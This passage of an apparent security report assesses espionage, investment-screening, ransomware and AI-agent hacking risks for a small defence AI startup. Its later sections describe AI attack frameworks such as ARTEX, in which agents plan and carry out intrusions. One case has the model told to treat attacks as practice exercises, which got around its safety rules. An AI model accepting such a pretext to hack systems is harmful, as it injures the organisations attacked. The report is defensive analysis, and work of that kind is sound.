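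CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes and has no separate category for AI or defence. The example company might fall under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research. The closest figure is for critical technologies, which accounted for 166 of the 347 cases. Japanese investors were involved in 20 of those, French investors in 16 and Chinese investors in eight. But Chinese investors filed 33 notices overall, more than investors from any other country, although that number includes deals that companies withdrew and refiled. Chinese investors may have little interest in buying such companies, or they may no longer try to do so openly because they expect a refusal.

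CFIUS's conditions show more clearly what officials fear. They include limits on sharing trade secrets, separate computer networks, restrictions on contact between company and investor, and advance notice of foreign visitors. Some companies must appoint a government-approved security officer and pay for independent audits. A large manufacturer can manage this, but in a company of 25 people the officer might be the only person working on security.

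Unreported deals are a weak point in both countries. CFIUS identified thousands of possible unreported deals in 2025, looked into 90 and asked for nine filings. British officials found 42 potential offences of completing a deal without the required approval, and fined nobody. They also called in six deals that the parties had not notified and issued final orders on three of them, according to Baker McKenzie, a far higher rate than for notified deals. Officials chose those six because they looked worrying, so their rate is a poor guide to unreported deals in general.

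CFIUS must also tell Congress whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to buy American critical technology firms. Its answer for 2025 is classified. Publicly, CFIUS reports only the intelligence agencies' judgement that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain such technology. Those methods could include hacking and recruiting employees as well as investment.

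Small companies may also face questions about foreign ties when they apply for research money. Two US programmes, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), fund early work at small companies, including work for the armed forces. STTR requires the company to work with a university or another research institution. A 2022 law required the agencies that award these grants to examine applicants' foreign ownership, financial obligations, employees, patents and cybersecurity. Congress reauthorised both programmes in 2026.

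Unlike a CFIUS review, which covers a single deal, a grant check covers the applicant. The example company could therefore accept a foreign investment that needs no CFIUS filing and still have to explain it to the Army two years later.

### Early checks and the cost of waiting

Security agencies want founders to look into investors before serious talks begin. The US edition of the NPSA and NCSC guidance, published by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, advises companies to find out where an investor's money comes from, whether the investor has links to foreign armed forces, and whether the law could force the investor to share data. It also advises founders to consider what they would lose if the investor backed out.

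NPSA gives investors similar advice about one another. A high-risk shareholder can make it harder for a company to raise more money or find a buyer, so a startup's other investors have a financial reason to care about who joins them. NPSA suggests that investors write security requirements into the funding agreement. The public evidence behind the advice is a handful of cases such as Smiths (Harlow), several of which rest on allegations.

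Founders and some investors object that government screening delays or deters money that young companies need. British officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notification in 2025–26, up from four in 2022–23, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). With the 30-day review added, a harmless deal can take about eight weeks. For deals that ended in a final order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). That is nearly six months, so a company with four months of cash would run out well before the order.

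In the United States, CFIUS cleared 67% of deals within the first 30 or 45 days. Cases that went to investigation took a median of 91 days. These figures leave out the more than 120 days between October 2025 and April 2026 when government funding lapsed and the deadlines stopped, though startups still had to pay salaries during that time.

Critics also argue that Britain reviews too many harmless deals. It receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *It's that time of the year again*), and Goodwin calculates that 98.9% of deals go ahead without intervention. The 98.9% figure is weak evidence of waste, because a system that deterred every dangerous buyer would also clear nearly every deal it reviewed.

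Claims about deterrence have the same problem. China's share of British call-ins fell from 41% to 30% in two years, and Baker McKenzie suggests that Chinese investors may be losing interest in British deals. A founder would see that as lost investment, though a security agency might consider it a success. Both firms earn fees from guiding companies through these reviews, and neither offers evidence from investors who stayed away.

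Versarien's case suggests how a review can harm a company already in serious trouble. It had put several of its businesses into administration the month before the order, and hoped to make its cash last until the end of August so that the joint venture's investment could arrive, according to Graphene-Info's *UK government blocks Versarien JV with Chinese company*. The UK government issued the order eleven days before the end of August, then revoked it in February 2026 because the joint venture was no longer going ahead. The review closed off one of Versarien's few ways to recover, though it did not cause the company's problems.

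Both governments accept part of the complaint. Britain plans to exempt some internal reorganisations and to stop requiring notifications from companies that merely use off-the-shelf AI. A British equivalent of the example company would not benefit from the AI change, because it builds its own models. The United States is testing a scheme to speed up investment from allied countries by collecting information from investors before they have a deal to file.

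The evidence of delay supports faster government reviews, but it is not a reason for founders to skip their own checks, which might take a few days and would show early whether a deal needs a filing. The example company could run these checks while it still has nine months of cash. Meanwhile, it could demonstrate its software on publicly available footage and keep the weights, the source code and the Army's files out of the folder it shares with investors.

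## Threat-intelligence reports on state espionage

A foreign intelligence service that cannot buy into a company or place somebody on its staff can still try to break into its network. Victims seldom talk about such attacks, so most public knowledge of them comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which security firms describe hacking groups, their methods and their targets. The most relevant is *Beyond the Battlefield*, which Google's team for tracking hackers, Google Threat Intelligence Group, published in February 2026. It covers the whole defence industry, of which small AI companies are a very small part.

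### How security firms collect their evidence

Security firms get much of their evidence from customers' machines. A customer's laptops and servers run a program that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a spreadsheet that starts copying passwords, and sends the details to the firm. The firm can then check whether the same thing has happened to anyone else.

Incident response covers fewer cases in more detail. A company that has found an intruder hires investigators, who copy disks, read logs and work out where the attacker went. *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly report from Google's investigations firm Mandiant, takes its figures from the targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025.

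Analysts also track the attackers' own servers. Hackers tend to set up their web addresses and rented computers in batches. DomainTools Investigations' *Phishing Campaign Targets Defense and Aerospace Firms Linked to Ukraine Conflict* starts with one fake address that imitated Ukroboronprom, a Ukrainian arms maker, and traces it to a small number of mail servers, each supporting dozens of addresses that imitated a single organisation. Seven of those servers together supported 490 fake addresses.

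Google can act against attackers, as well as track them, when they rent computers from Google. In February 2026, it shut down the cloud projects of a China-linked group that spied on telecoms companies and governments. Google had tracked the group since 2017 and found 53 victims, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts ‘Prolific, Elusive’ China-Linked Actor* (2026).

Analysts then sort the intrusions into groups by shared malware, servers and habits. According to Bloomberg Government's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* (2025), Google labels a new group "UNC" and a number when the intrusions seem to belong together but analysts have not yet linked them to a known group. Careless attackers make the sorting easier. *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Russia-linked group whose fake conference invitation still mentioned "Embassy security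 policy", left over from its previous fake invitation. The same group once used an email address almost identical to one that a related group had used a year earlier.

Each firm sorts hackers into groups and names them independently. The group that Google calls UNC5125 is also called FlyingYeti and UAC-0149. Other trackers have used "UNC5221" and "Silk Typhoon" for the same hackers, but Google does not currently treat them as one group. Anyone who adds up the groups in several reports will probably count some of them twice.

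### What "linked to" a state means

Readers cannot tell from phrases such as "China-nexus" and "linked to Russia" whether a group's members are intelligence officers, contractors like I-Soon or criminals whom a government tolerates. The strength of the evidence also varies widely.

Recorded Future (2026), another security firm, reports that several Western governments attribute the group it calls BlueDelta, better known as Fancy Bear, to Russian military intelligence with high confidence. The group has targeted defence contractors and weapons suppliers since at least the mid-2000s. Google has only moderate confidence that a group called UNC6293 belongs to APT29, an older Russia-linked group, and describes UNC5976, which has imitated European defence firms, as a suspected Russian group.

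DomainTools Investigations did not say who was behind the 490 addresses it found, but thought the motive was espionage connected with the war in Ukraine. The addresses imitated organisations in Britain, France, Norway and Sweden, among other countries, and UNC5976 has imitated companies in all four. UNC5976 may be responsible, but many other hackers have reasons to be interested in European arms makers.

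These confidence levels are analysts' judgements. No defendant contests them, and the firms rarely publish enough for an outsider to repeat the work.

### Drone makers as targets and as bait

Google found that Russia-linked hackers and activists were trying to get into defence contractors as well as military systems, and that they concentrated on organisations involved with drones. ThreatBeat's *Threats to the defense industrial base* reprints the opening of Google's study, which includes this finding. The Hacker News (2026) gives a group-by-group account.

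UNC5125 targeted Ukrainian drone units. It used an online questionnaire to gather information about prospective drone operators and sent malware to at least one operator through a messaging app. It also built a website imitating a Ukrainian military AI company to spread phone malware that steals passwords and other data.

That company is the closest match to the example company in the published accounts of the study. The hackers used its name as bait because soldiers had reason to trust it. Nothing in those accounts suggests that the hackers broke into the company itself. A small company would probably learn of such an imitation only when a customer complained, but a monthly search for new web addresses that resemble its own would reveal some cases earlier.

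UNC5976 used the same trick on a larger scale. *Battlefield innovation drives surge in cyber attacks on defence contractors* (Page, 2026) reports that from January 2025 it ran websites imitating defence contractors and telecoms providers in Britain, Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. It aimed to collect passwords and gain initial access to organisations connected with arms production and military communications.

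Paganini reports that by August 2026 the group had switched to sending people to a fake file-sharing page with what looks like a Google sign-in prompt. Anyone who signs in gives the attackers a token that lets them into the account. Google shut down the servers behind this. Within three months the group had set up at least twelve new web addresses and begun moving to other hosting companies, so a list of known bad addresses goes out of date quickly.

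An attacker with a stolen token could read an engineer's mailbox and shared files, and use them to write convincing messages to customers from the engineer's real account. A small company can easily miss the theft because the employee signed in willingly and may have completed the second login step. The account may also be personal, in which case the employer has no right to monitor it. Google found that attackers often seem to make first contact through a private messaging app, which a company's email filter does not check.

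The most useful record is the list of outside programs that can access the company's accounts. An administrator at the example company could review 25 people's permissions in about an hour, remove any that nobody recognises and require approval for new ones. Alerts about logins from unusual places would also help, although attackers can route their traffic through an ordinary home connection.

It is unclear how much UNC5976 threatens a western startup. According to the August findings, the group focuses on Ukraine and Armenia, so it may have imitated some West European firms to lure people outside Western Europe. In April 2026 the group distributed a malicious Excel plug-in through a web address that imitated a Ukrainian research institute. The target may have been a Ukrainian aerospace and imaging company, whose work is similar to the example company's, but Google could not reconstruct the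 whole attack.

Attackers can also use stolen data in later attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026) reports that Mandiant and Google linked another Russia-linked group to a 2026 break-in at a US organisation and found that data stolen in 2025 had made it easier. Even a stolen contact list, which may look harmless, can help someone write a believable email.

### Recruiters with nothing to offer

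In North Korea's remote-worker scheme, an impostor applies for a job. Other North Korean and Iranian groups pose as the employer.

*North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), by the European security firm ESET, describes attacks on several European defence companies, some of them heavily involved in drones. ESET attributes the attacks to Lazarus, a North Korea-aligned group, and considers them part of a long-running campaign called Operation DreamJob. Infosecurity Magazine's *Lazarus Group’s Operation DreamJob Targets European Defense Firms* identifies the targets as a metal engineering company, an aircraft components manufacturer and a defence contractor.

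The attack starts with an attractive job offer. *An Offer You Can Refuse* (Galli, Ion and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mandiant investigators saw a North Korea-linked group pose as a recruiter for prominent companies and adapt real job descriptions to suit its targets. The candidate then opens a document or program that supposedly belongs to the application but contains malware. ESET found that in the 2025 attacks Lazarus had hidden malware in altered copies of open-source software, which an engineer would have little reason to distrust.

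ESET thinks the attackers probably wanted to steal designs and manufacturing know-how, partly because the attacks coincided with reported progress in North Korea's own drone programme. That is a sensible inference from the choice of victims, but it would be stronger if ESET had published a list of the files the attackers took.

Iran-linked groups use similar methods. One of them, UNC1549, has run fake job portals in the name of aerospace, technology and thermal-imaging companies, including drone makers, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns*. Google believes the portals probably targeted people interested in working for major defence contractors. Another group, UNC6446, offered jobseekers CV-building and personality-test programs that installed malware.

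If the candidate opens the file on a work laptop, the attacker gets access to whatever that laptop can reach. Even a candidate who opens nothing may send a CV that names the company's projects, tools and customers. For the example company, a detailed CV from the engineer who trained the model could reveal a fair amount of algorithmic insight.

Employers rarely hear about these approaches, because people do not tell their boss that they are looking for another job. Large companies have this problem too, but they can compare reports from hundreds of staff. The founders of a small company could promise that nobody will get into trouble for reporting a strange job offer, and lend staff a spare laptop without company data for coding tests. Software that flags unfamiliar programs on work laptops would catch some of what people do not report.

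Attackers may target the engineer's employer to reach another company. Mandiant has investigated UNC1549's attacks on aerospace and defence organisations since mid-2024, and *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group reached defence firms through suppliers with weaker protection. Attackers could use the example company's test keys to reach a defence firm in the same way.

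AI is making it quicker to approach people individually. Google found that UNC2970, the group in the Mandiant investigation, had used its Gemini chatbot to research targets and plan campaigns. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers now use AI to impersonate recruiters, analyse stolen information and spread through networks. If tailoring a job offer takes a minute rather than an afternoon, hackers can send one to everyone at a 25-person startup instead of concentrating on senior engineers at large contractors.

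### Spying through routers and firewalls

China-linked groups have carried out more intrusions against defence and aerospace organisations over the past two years than groups linked to any other state Google tracks. Press accounts of Google's study give this ranking but not the number of intrusions.

These groups often get in through network edge devices, the routers, firewalls and VPN appliances that connect a company's network to the internet. According to Google, Chinese espionage groups have exploited more than two dozen zero-days in these devices since 2020. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, so installing every update on time doesn't protect customers from it at first.

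An intruder who controls a VPN appliance may be able to collect passwords as staff log in, and can remain there after the company has cleaned every laptop. Security software usually can't run on these appliances. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat-intelligence group, calls this a "visibility gap" and believes Chinese hackers choose such equipment because of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud*.

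At a small company, the router may have sat in a cupboard since the office opened, and the person who installed it may have left. In a shared building, it may belong to the landlord. Nobody reads its logs, and it may keep them for only a few days. The signs of an intrusion would be administrator accounts that nobody remembers creating, changed settings, and connections from the router to unexpected places. To see these signs, the company has to send the logs to another system, where the intruder cannot delete them.

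Blocking foreign connections would not help much, because China-linked groups send their traffic through networks of hijacked devices in homes and businesses. An attack on a company in Denver can appear to come from a house in the same city.

Attacks that begin after a flaw becomes public may threaten a small company more than zero-days do. CrowdStrike (2026), a large US security firm, reported in August that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. If the example company's engineer updates the firewall on the first of each month, a fix will wait about 15 days on average. Automatic updates would cut that to hours. Better still, a company whose work is all in cloud services may not need a VPN appliance at all.

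Moving to the cloud changes the risk but does not remove it. Since March 2025, Mandiant has investigated intrusions by UNC5221 and closely related China-linked groups at law firms, outsourcing companies, technology firms and providers of online software. Google thinks access to such victims may help the attackers find new zero-days and reach the victims' customers. The example company uses 15 cloud services and cannot inspect the network of any of them. To learn of an intrusion at a provider, it would have to rely on the provider's warning or notice a strange login to its own account.

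The median time between a break-in and its discovery rose in 2025, and Mandiant attributes the increase to espionage groups and insiders who wanted long-term access. *Chinese Hackers Targeting AI, Cyber and National Defense Research* (Alger, 2026) reports that one China-linked group, UNC6508, went unnoticed for more than a year. In one intrusion, the group waited three months before installing its main malware. The malware then interfered with the infected software's upgrade process, so an ordinary update might not have removed it.

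UNC6508's regular targets were servers for managing medical research data, although the title of Alger's article makes the group look like an ideal example of a state hunting for military AI. The organisations Google described worked on subjects such as drug trials, public health and military readiness. According to SecurityWeek, Google does not know how the attackers got in, but suspects they used old versions of the software. For a small defence AI company, the case mostly shows the risk of leaving forgotten servers running.

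A zero-day is also weaker evidence of a government's involvement than it used to be. In its 2025 count, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware makers than to traditional state espionage groups. Among the state groups, those linked to China still accounted for the most.

### What CrowdStrike's 58% measures

According to CrowdStrike's report on the technology sector, China-linked groups carried out more than 58% of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms between April 2025 and March 2026. This figure is often used to sum up the Chinese threat to AI companies, but it excludes criminal attacks and attacks on other industries, and CrowdStrike's summary does not give the number of intrusions.

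Several other percentages from the same report have different denominators. In a hands-on intrusion, a person operates inside the victim's system instead of leaving malware to run on its own.

| Share | Who or what it describes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| More than 58% | China-linked groups | State-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology firms |
| 47% | Famous Chollima, a North Korean group | State-sponsored hands-on intrusions at technology firms |
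| 65% | Criminals | All hands-on intrusions at technology firms |
| 20% | Technology firms | Hands-on intrusions in all industries, first quarter of 2026 |

CrowdStrike confuses two of these in its own publicity. In a podcast description, it calls the 58% a share of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions", another term for hands-on ones. If that were right, China-linked groups and one North Korean group would together account for at least 105% of the total. The summary's wording, "targeted intrusions", must be the correct one, although CrowdStrike does not explain there how it separates the two kinds.

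The summary introduces the 58% figure with "Based on observed targeting patterns". If CrowdStrike attributes an attack to China partly because the victim has something China wants, its finding that Chinese hackers pursue such victims is partly circular. The phrase may only be loose wording, and the firm presumably also compares malware and servers.

The evidence of a link to AI is weaker still. According to TechInformed, the sector covers computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, so it includes AI companies but does not list them separately. CrowdStrike's summary describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" for China because the country wants technological self-sufficiency. CrowdStrike (2026) nevertheless titled its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", which presents a probable motive as an actual theft.

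The examples in the summary fit the cautious version better. One group mainly targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government messages. Another, Murky Panda, tried common passwords against more than 340 mostly American organisations in many industries. Such a sweep could easily include a startup whose product nobody in China had heard of. Long, unique passwords and a second login step would stop most such attempts.

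### Whether states now hunt small AI startups

Luke McNamara, a senior analyst at Google, argues in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that attackers pursue everyone "down to startups building niche products". He believes defence companies' biggest mistake is to assume that hackers care only about large contractors. NDTV, citing *The Guardian*, also reports that hackers are now targeting smaller companies in industrial supply chains.

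The claim that states have turned to small AI startups is plausible, but Google, CrowdStrike and ESET have published no figures for attacks on AI companies. Neither McNamara nor the press accounts of Google's study give the number of startups that hackers have attacked. CrowdStrike's summary does not divide victims by size, and ESET's account of its three European companies gives their line of business but not their headcount.

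To test whether state-linked attackers have become more interested in small defence AI companies, a researcher would need to know how many such companies exist, how many of them these attackers have tried to break into, and how both numbers have changed. If the number of companies grew from 200 to 400 in two years, the number of attacks could double without any attacker becoming more interested in them.

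Even if security firms published the data they hold, it would not settle the question. Google's study draws on internal data about its defence customers, according to CybersecAsia's *Defense industrial bases face evolving cyber threats in 2026* (2026). A company of 25 people is less likely to pay for expensive monitoring or call in Mandiant, so small companies are probably underrepresented in such data, and nobody can tell by how much.

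This leaves a handful of suggestive cases, such as the imitation of a Ukrainian military AI company and the possible attack on an imaging firm, and good evidence that Russia, North Korea and Iran are interested in drones. A bulletin from the FBI and the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center also lists high-technology companies among the targets of Russian intelligence, but the list also includes universities, media organisations and activist groups. This is enough for a founder to assume that state-linked hackers might attack the company, though nobody has shown that the danger is greater than it was two years ago.

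Commercial interest is another reason to treat these reports with caution. Google released its study just before the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Google's *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats* summarises the findings, then promotes the company's cloud, AI and security products to armed forces and argues against rules that favour local suppliers. The security firm DomainTools Investigations raised a similar concern in its *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026), which recommended another Google report, on hackers' use of AI, but warned of "perverse incentives" in that kind of reporting.

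A threat-intelligence firm that invented attacks would risk its reputation with customers, who can check their own logs. Firms are more likely to exaggerate through what they choose to publish and how they word the headline. The descriptions of methods are the most dependable part of these reports because investigators can examine the malware and fake web pages directly. Rankings of countries depend on who the firm's customers are, and statements about motive are mostly inference.

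A finding is more reliable when firms that collected their evidence separately agree on it. ESET and Google both found hackers posing as recruiters to reach people in the drone industry, so that finding is fairly solid. Repetition in the press adds much less, since at least four of the February 2026 news reports about hackers pursuing defence suppliers describe the same Google study and so count as one source.

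## Incident reports on crime, suppliers and AI-run attacks

Reports on individual break-ins can give details that are missing from counts of hacking groups, such as which files the attackers took and who agrees that the theft happened. These reports come from victims, governments, security firms and occasionally the criminals. Few of the victims resemble a small defence AI company, though many hold similar data.

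### Ransomware at defence suppliers

Many ransomware gangs copy a victim's files before locking them, so they can also threaten to publish the copies. Lynx, a gang that appeared in 2024 and probably operates from Russia, does this.

In October 2025, Lynx was claiming on its website that it had copied about four terabytes of data from eight Royal Air Force and Royal Navy bases the month before. One was RAF Lakenheath, where the US Air Force keeps F-35 jets. The break-in was actually at Dodd Group, a Shropshire company that does maintenance and construction work at military sites, according to *Russia-Linked Hackers Claim Ransomware Attack on MoD contractor, Allege 4TB Data Theft* (Page, 2025).

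Dodd Group confirmed that an intruder had temporary access to part of its systems. It did not say how the intruder got in, and it was still checking whether the published files were its own. The Ministry of Defence said only that it was investigating. Britain's data protection regulator confirmed that Dodd Group had reported the incident. The four-terabyte figure therefore comes only from the gang, which has a reason to exaggerate because a bigger theft may bring a bigger ransom.

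The files that Lynx began to publish reportedly include staff names and mobile numbers, vehicle registrations, visitor logs and documents marked "Official Sensitive". A foreign intelligence service would want to know who visits an F-35 base and what they drive, and it can download the logs without hacking anyone once a gang has published them. Lynx also threatens to sell what it takes, and a foreign state could be the buyer. Page reports that British officials find espionage and extortion increasingly hard to tell apart, but a theft for ransom can help a foreign state even if the gang has never dealt with one.

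Lynx had publicly promised not to attack government institutions. Either the promise meant little or the gang did not check carefully who the builders it robbed were working for. A small defence AI company should not expect such promises to protect it.

A few months earlier, a breach at another British defence supplier, Inflite The Jet Centre, exposed personal data on nearly 3,700 people. Such a breach can mostly harm people who have never heard of the supplier. Those exposed here included Afghans whom Britain had resettled, and a leaked name could endanger their relatives at home.

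Neither company builds AI. CrowdStrike counted 572 technology firms that criminals named on extortion sites in the year to March 2026. It also found access brokers, who break into networks and sell the way in, advertising access to 277 technology organisations, nearly 30% more than before. The count of 572 leaves out victims that paid before the gang named them, and it may include some whose losses the gang exaggerated. A state-linked attacker could buy a login from an access broker, which is another way for crime to turn into espionage.

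A good backup would let the example company go back to work after a ransomware attack without paying the gang to unlock its files, but the gang would still have the data it had copied. If the company refused to pay and the gang offered the model weights for sale, the US Army would have to assume that an opponent might buy them. Deleting video and old model versions that nobody needs would at least leave a gang with less to sell.

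### Secrets that other organisations hold

Outside organisations hold much of the example company's confidential data. Its 15 cloud services hold most of its files, the drone maker has the company's test results, and any outside firm it pays to label video has the video. Government offices have its contracts and export applications. A breach at any of these can expose the company's data, however well it guards its own accounts.

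Hackers breached Canada's export-permit website, New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), in a suspected AI-assisted attack, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (2026). Companies use the site to apply for permits to export military and strategic goods. It processed 5,724 export applications in 2025, according to the same article. Official statements about attacks on the government's networks changed considerably over the autumn.

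| Date in 2026 | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| 29 September | No indication that anyone had compromised government systems, despite reports of AI agents probing public websites |
| 22 October | Urgent repairs to two critical software flaws, and again no known compromise |
| 30 November | A breach of NEXCOL, discovered on 25 November, with no word on whether the intruders took anything |
| By 2 December | Theft of data from government networks, with about 125,000 documents affected |

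The last row comes from the Associated Press's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). The government has not linked the NEXCOL breach to the two earlier episodes, so the September and October statements may have been correct at the time. But the announcement of 30 November left out the most important fact, which came out within about two days. The government suspects that the attackers used AI tools. When it announced the breach, it had not published its evidence, named the attackers or explained how they got in.

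An export application normally names the product, the buyer and the intended use, and may include technical specifications. An attacker who copied enough applications could learn which startups sell what to which armies without attacking the startups themselves. An applicant can't control the security of a ministry's website, but it can send only what the form requires and keep a copy of everything it submits, so that it can work out within an hour what a breach has exposed. It should also be suspicious of any email about the breach, because officials said they were contacting affected users and impostors could pose as those officials.

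American companies have similar reasons to worry. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all disclosed breaches in the autumn of 2026. The example company's customer is part of the Department of Defense. The company can't tell from a list of breached departments whether its own documents were stolen, so it would have to ask its contracting officer.

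Software suppliers hold even more of a startup's secrets, and an attacker who breaks into one can reach many customers. In October 2026 Microsoft linked an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT-support companies, to a China-linked group called Storm-0940. The cloud security firm Wiz then found an attacker with similar tools and servers probing the login pages of several other IT and software suppliers, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). The attacker was looking for customer data and ways around the login checks. Wiz described only attempts, which are weaker evidence than a confirmed theft.

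Within minutes of first contact, the attacker's software downloaded program code, settings files and technical documentation that any visitor could open on the suppliers' websites. A small defence AI company is likely to leave similar files on its test site, because they save its developers time. One of the example company's engineers could check for them in an afternoon.

### How an AI attack tool works

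The software Wiz observed was ARTEX, an AI attack tool. The AI agents in such tools carry out much of a break-in, such as scanning, logging in and spreading, with little human direction. Government agencies call these tools "agentic offensive frameworks". Many were designed for professional testers, who have a client's permission to break into its network and look for weaknesses.

An ARTEX user enters a target and a goal. A planning agent chooses each step, and other agents carry it out with ordinary hacking programs. They add each result to a shared map of the target's machines and weaknesses, which the planner checks before choosing the next step. If one route fails, the agents try another, and they can follow several at once.

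A Chinese developer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and by late September attackers had used it against South Korean banks. The developer stopped sharing the code on 8 October. By then, other users had made more than 12,000 copies, so the decision probably changed little.

Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world*, describes a similar system that Italy's cybersecurity agency found. One agent assigned tasks and checked the results, while five others gathered information, mapped targets, looked for flaws, broke in and maintained access. Built-in instructions told the AI model to treat each attack as a practice exercise, which got around its safety rules. According to the Italian agency, the agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours and worked without human help. Canada's cyber agency wrote in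 October that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", because people still chose the targets and supervised. Both accounts could be right if a person chooses the target and the agents then carry out the attack on their own.

### The campaign against 200 organisations

The best-documented campaign using an AI attack tool, ARTEX, began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that combined ARTEX with the Chinese large language model DeepSeek and a commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the attackers' control server intermittently exposed its files to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the AI agents' work from it.

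Press reports of the campaign give several numbers that measure different things. The numbers come from Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

| Organisations | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | All those that the group targeted |
| About 140 | Those with a confirmed break-in, or with evidence that gave CrowdStrike moderate confidence of one |
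| 9 | Those where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers did something after breaking in |
| At least 12 | Additional ones where the group tried common passwords or looked for login details |
| 19 | Targets in the US drug, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial industries |

The headline figure of 140 comes from CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70% of the targets were compromised. It combines confirmed and probable break-ins, and neither account gives the number of each. In some of these cases, the attackers may have installed a way back in and moved on. Nine is too low an estimate of the damage, because CrowdStrike can confirm only what the transcripts and its own monitoring recorded. The number of organisations that lost data is probably between nine and 140.

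Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cites confirmation from a victim or a government. The 19 American organisations are listed only as targets, and these accounts do not show that any US defence company lost files.

One intrusion in the transcripts is a warning for small companies. The attackers gave an agent authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for the company's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use from outside the office. It used these settings, with a VPN key that had apparently leaked in 2024, to get further into the network.

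None of those steps required a zero-day. Changing the keys whenever an employee left, or once a year, would have stopped the first step. The example company probably has keys just as old, because the engineer who created them has been too busy with the product to change them. Its staff have probably also emailed each other passwords.

A human operator still directed the agents, telling them to collect administrators' passwords and find out which machines had security software. CrowdStrike thinks the tool let a small team attack more organisations than it could have by hand, but did not change the team's goals.

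In November, Google reported that attackers had used a different AI attack tool, Cairn, against the US aerospace sector, which would include the example company's drone software. According to Greig, Google wrote that Cairn was good at starting with only a target's internet address and continuing until it achieved the attacker's goal. Greig refers to intrusions at "companies", while DiMolfetta's headline mentions a single intrusion. Greig does not name the victims, give their size or describe what the attackers took. His account is good evidence that attackers have used such tools on companies in this line of work, but it does not show how often.

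### Cheaper attacks and less time to respond

Small companies used to have some protection because skilled hackers had limited time. A hacker who spent a week breaking into a 25-person startup could not spend that week on a large arms maker. Kapko quotes Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike as saying that human attackers typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, whereas with the ARTEX tool the rate could exceed 1,500. The tool's agents may waste many of their commands on things an experienced hacker would skip, but this matters little because each command takes so little effort.

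In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. At an assumed price of 30 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $420. A simpler target would presumably cost less. At these prices, an attacker who has already set up the tool has little reason to skip a startup, even one unlikely to have anything of value.

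AI attack tools also help less skilled attackers. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that one attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the agent to find a way in, without saying what to look for. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to the database behind a website.

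Running these tools still takes some knowledge. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. He is watching for services that would run the tools for a fee, as ransomware gangs already do with their software. Such services would let criminals who cannot set up an agent themselves attack small companies.

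The shorter time to respond may be harder for a small company to deal with. Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. An intruder who began such an attack on the example company at 7 p.m. on a Friday could control its cloud accounts before 10 p.m. The engineer who manages those accounts might not read the first alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, 59 hours later. A large contractor with staff watching its network all night would have a chance of interrupting the attack.

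A company of 25 people cannot afford a night shift, so it has to decide in advance how to handle attacks at night. It could set its login system to lock any account that suddenly starts behaving like an automated program, though this will sometimes lock out an engineer working late. It could also let two people suspend accounts from their phones without asking the founders.

Outside help may be slow to arrive. Greig cites a Reuters report that incident-response firms had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. A startup that first looks for such a firm on the day of an attack will compete with larger and richer victims for its help.

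### How familiar the attacks are

On 24 November, the NCSC warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the agency warned that future tools might be quieter. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but that an AI agent can find in minutes.

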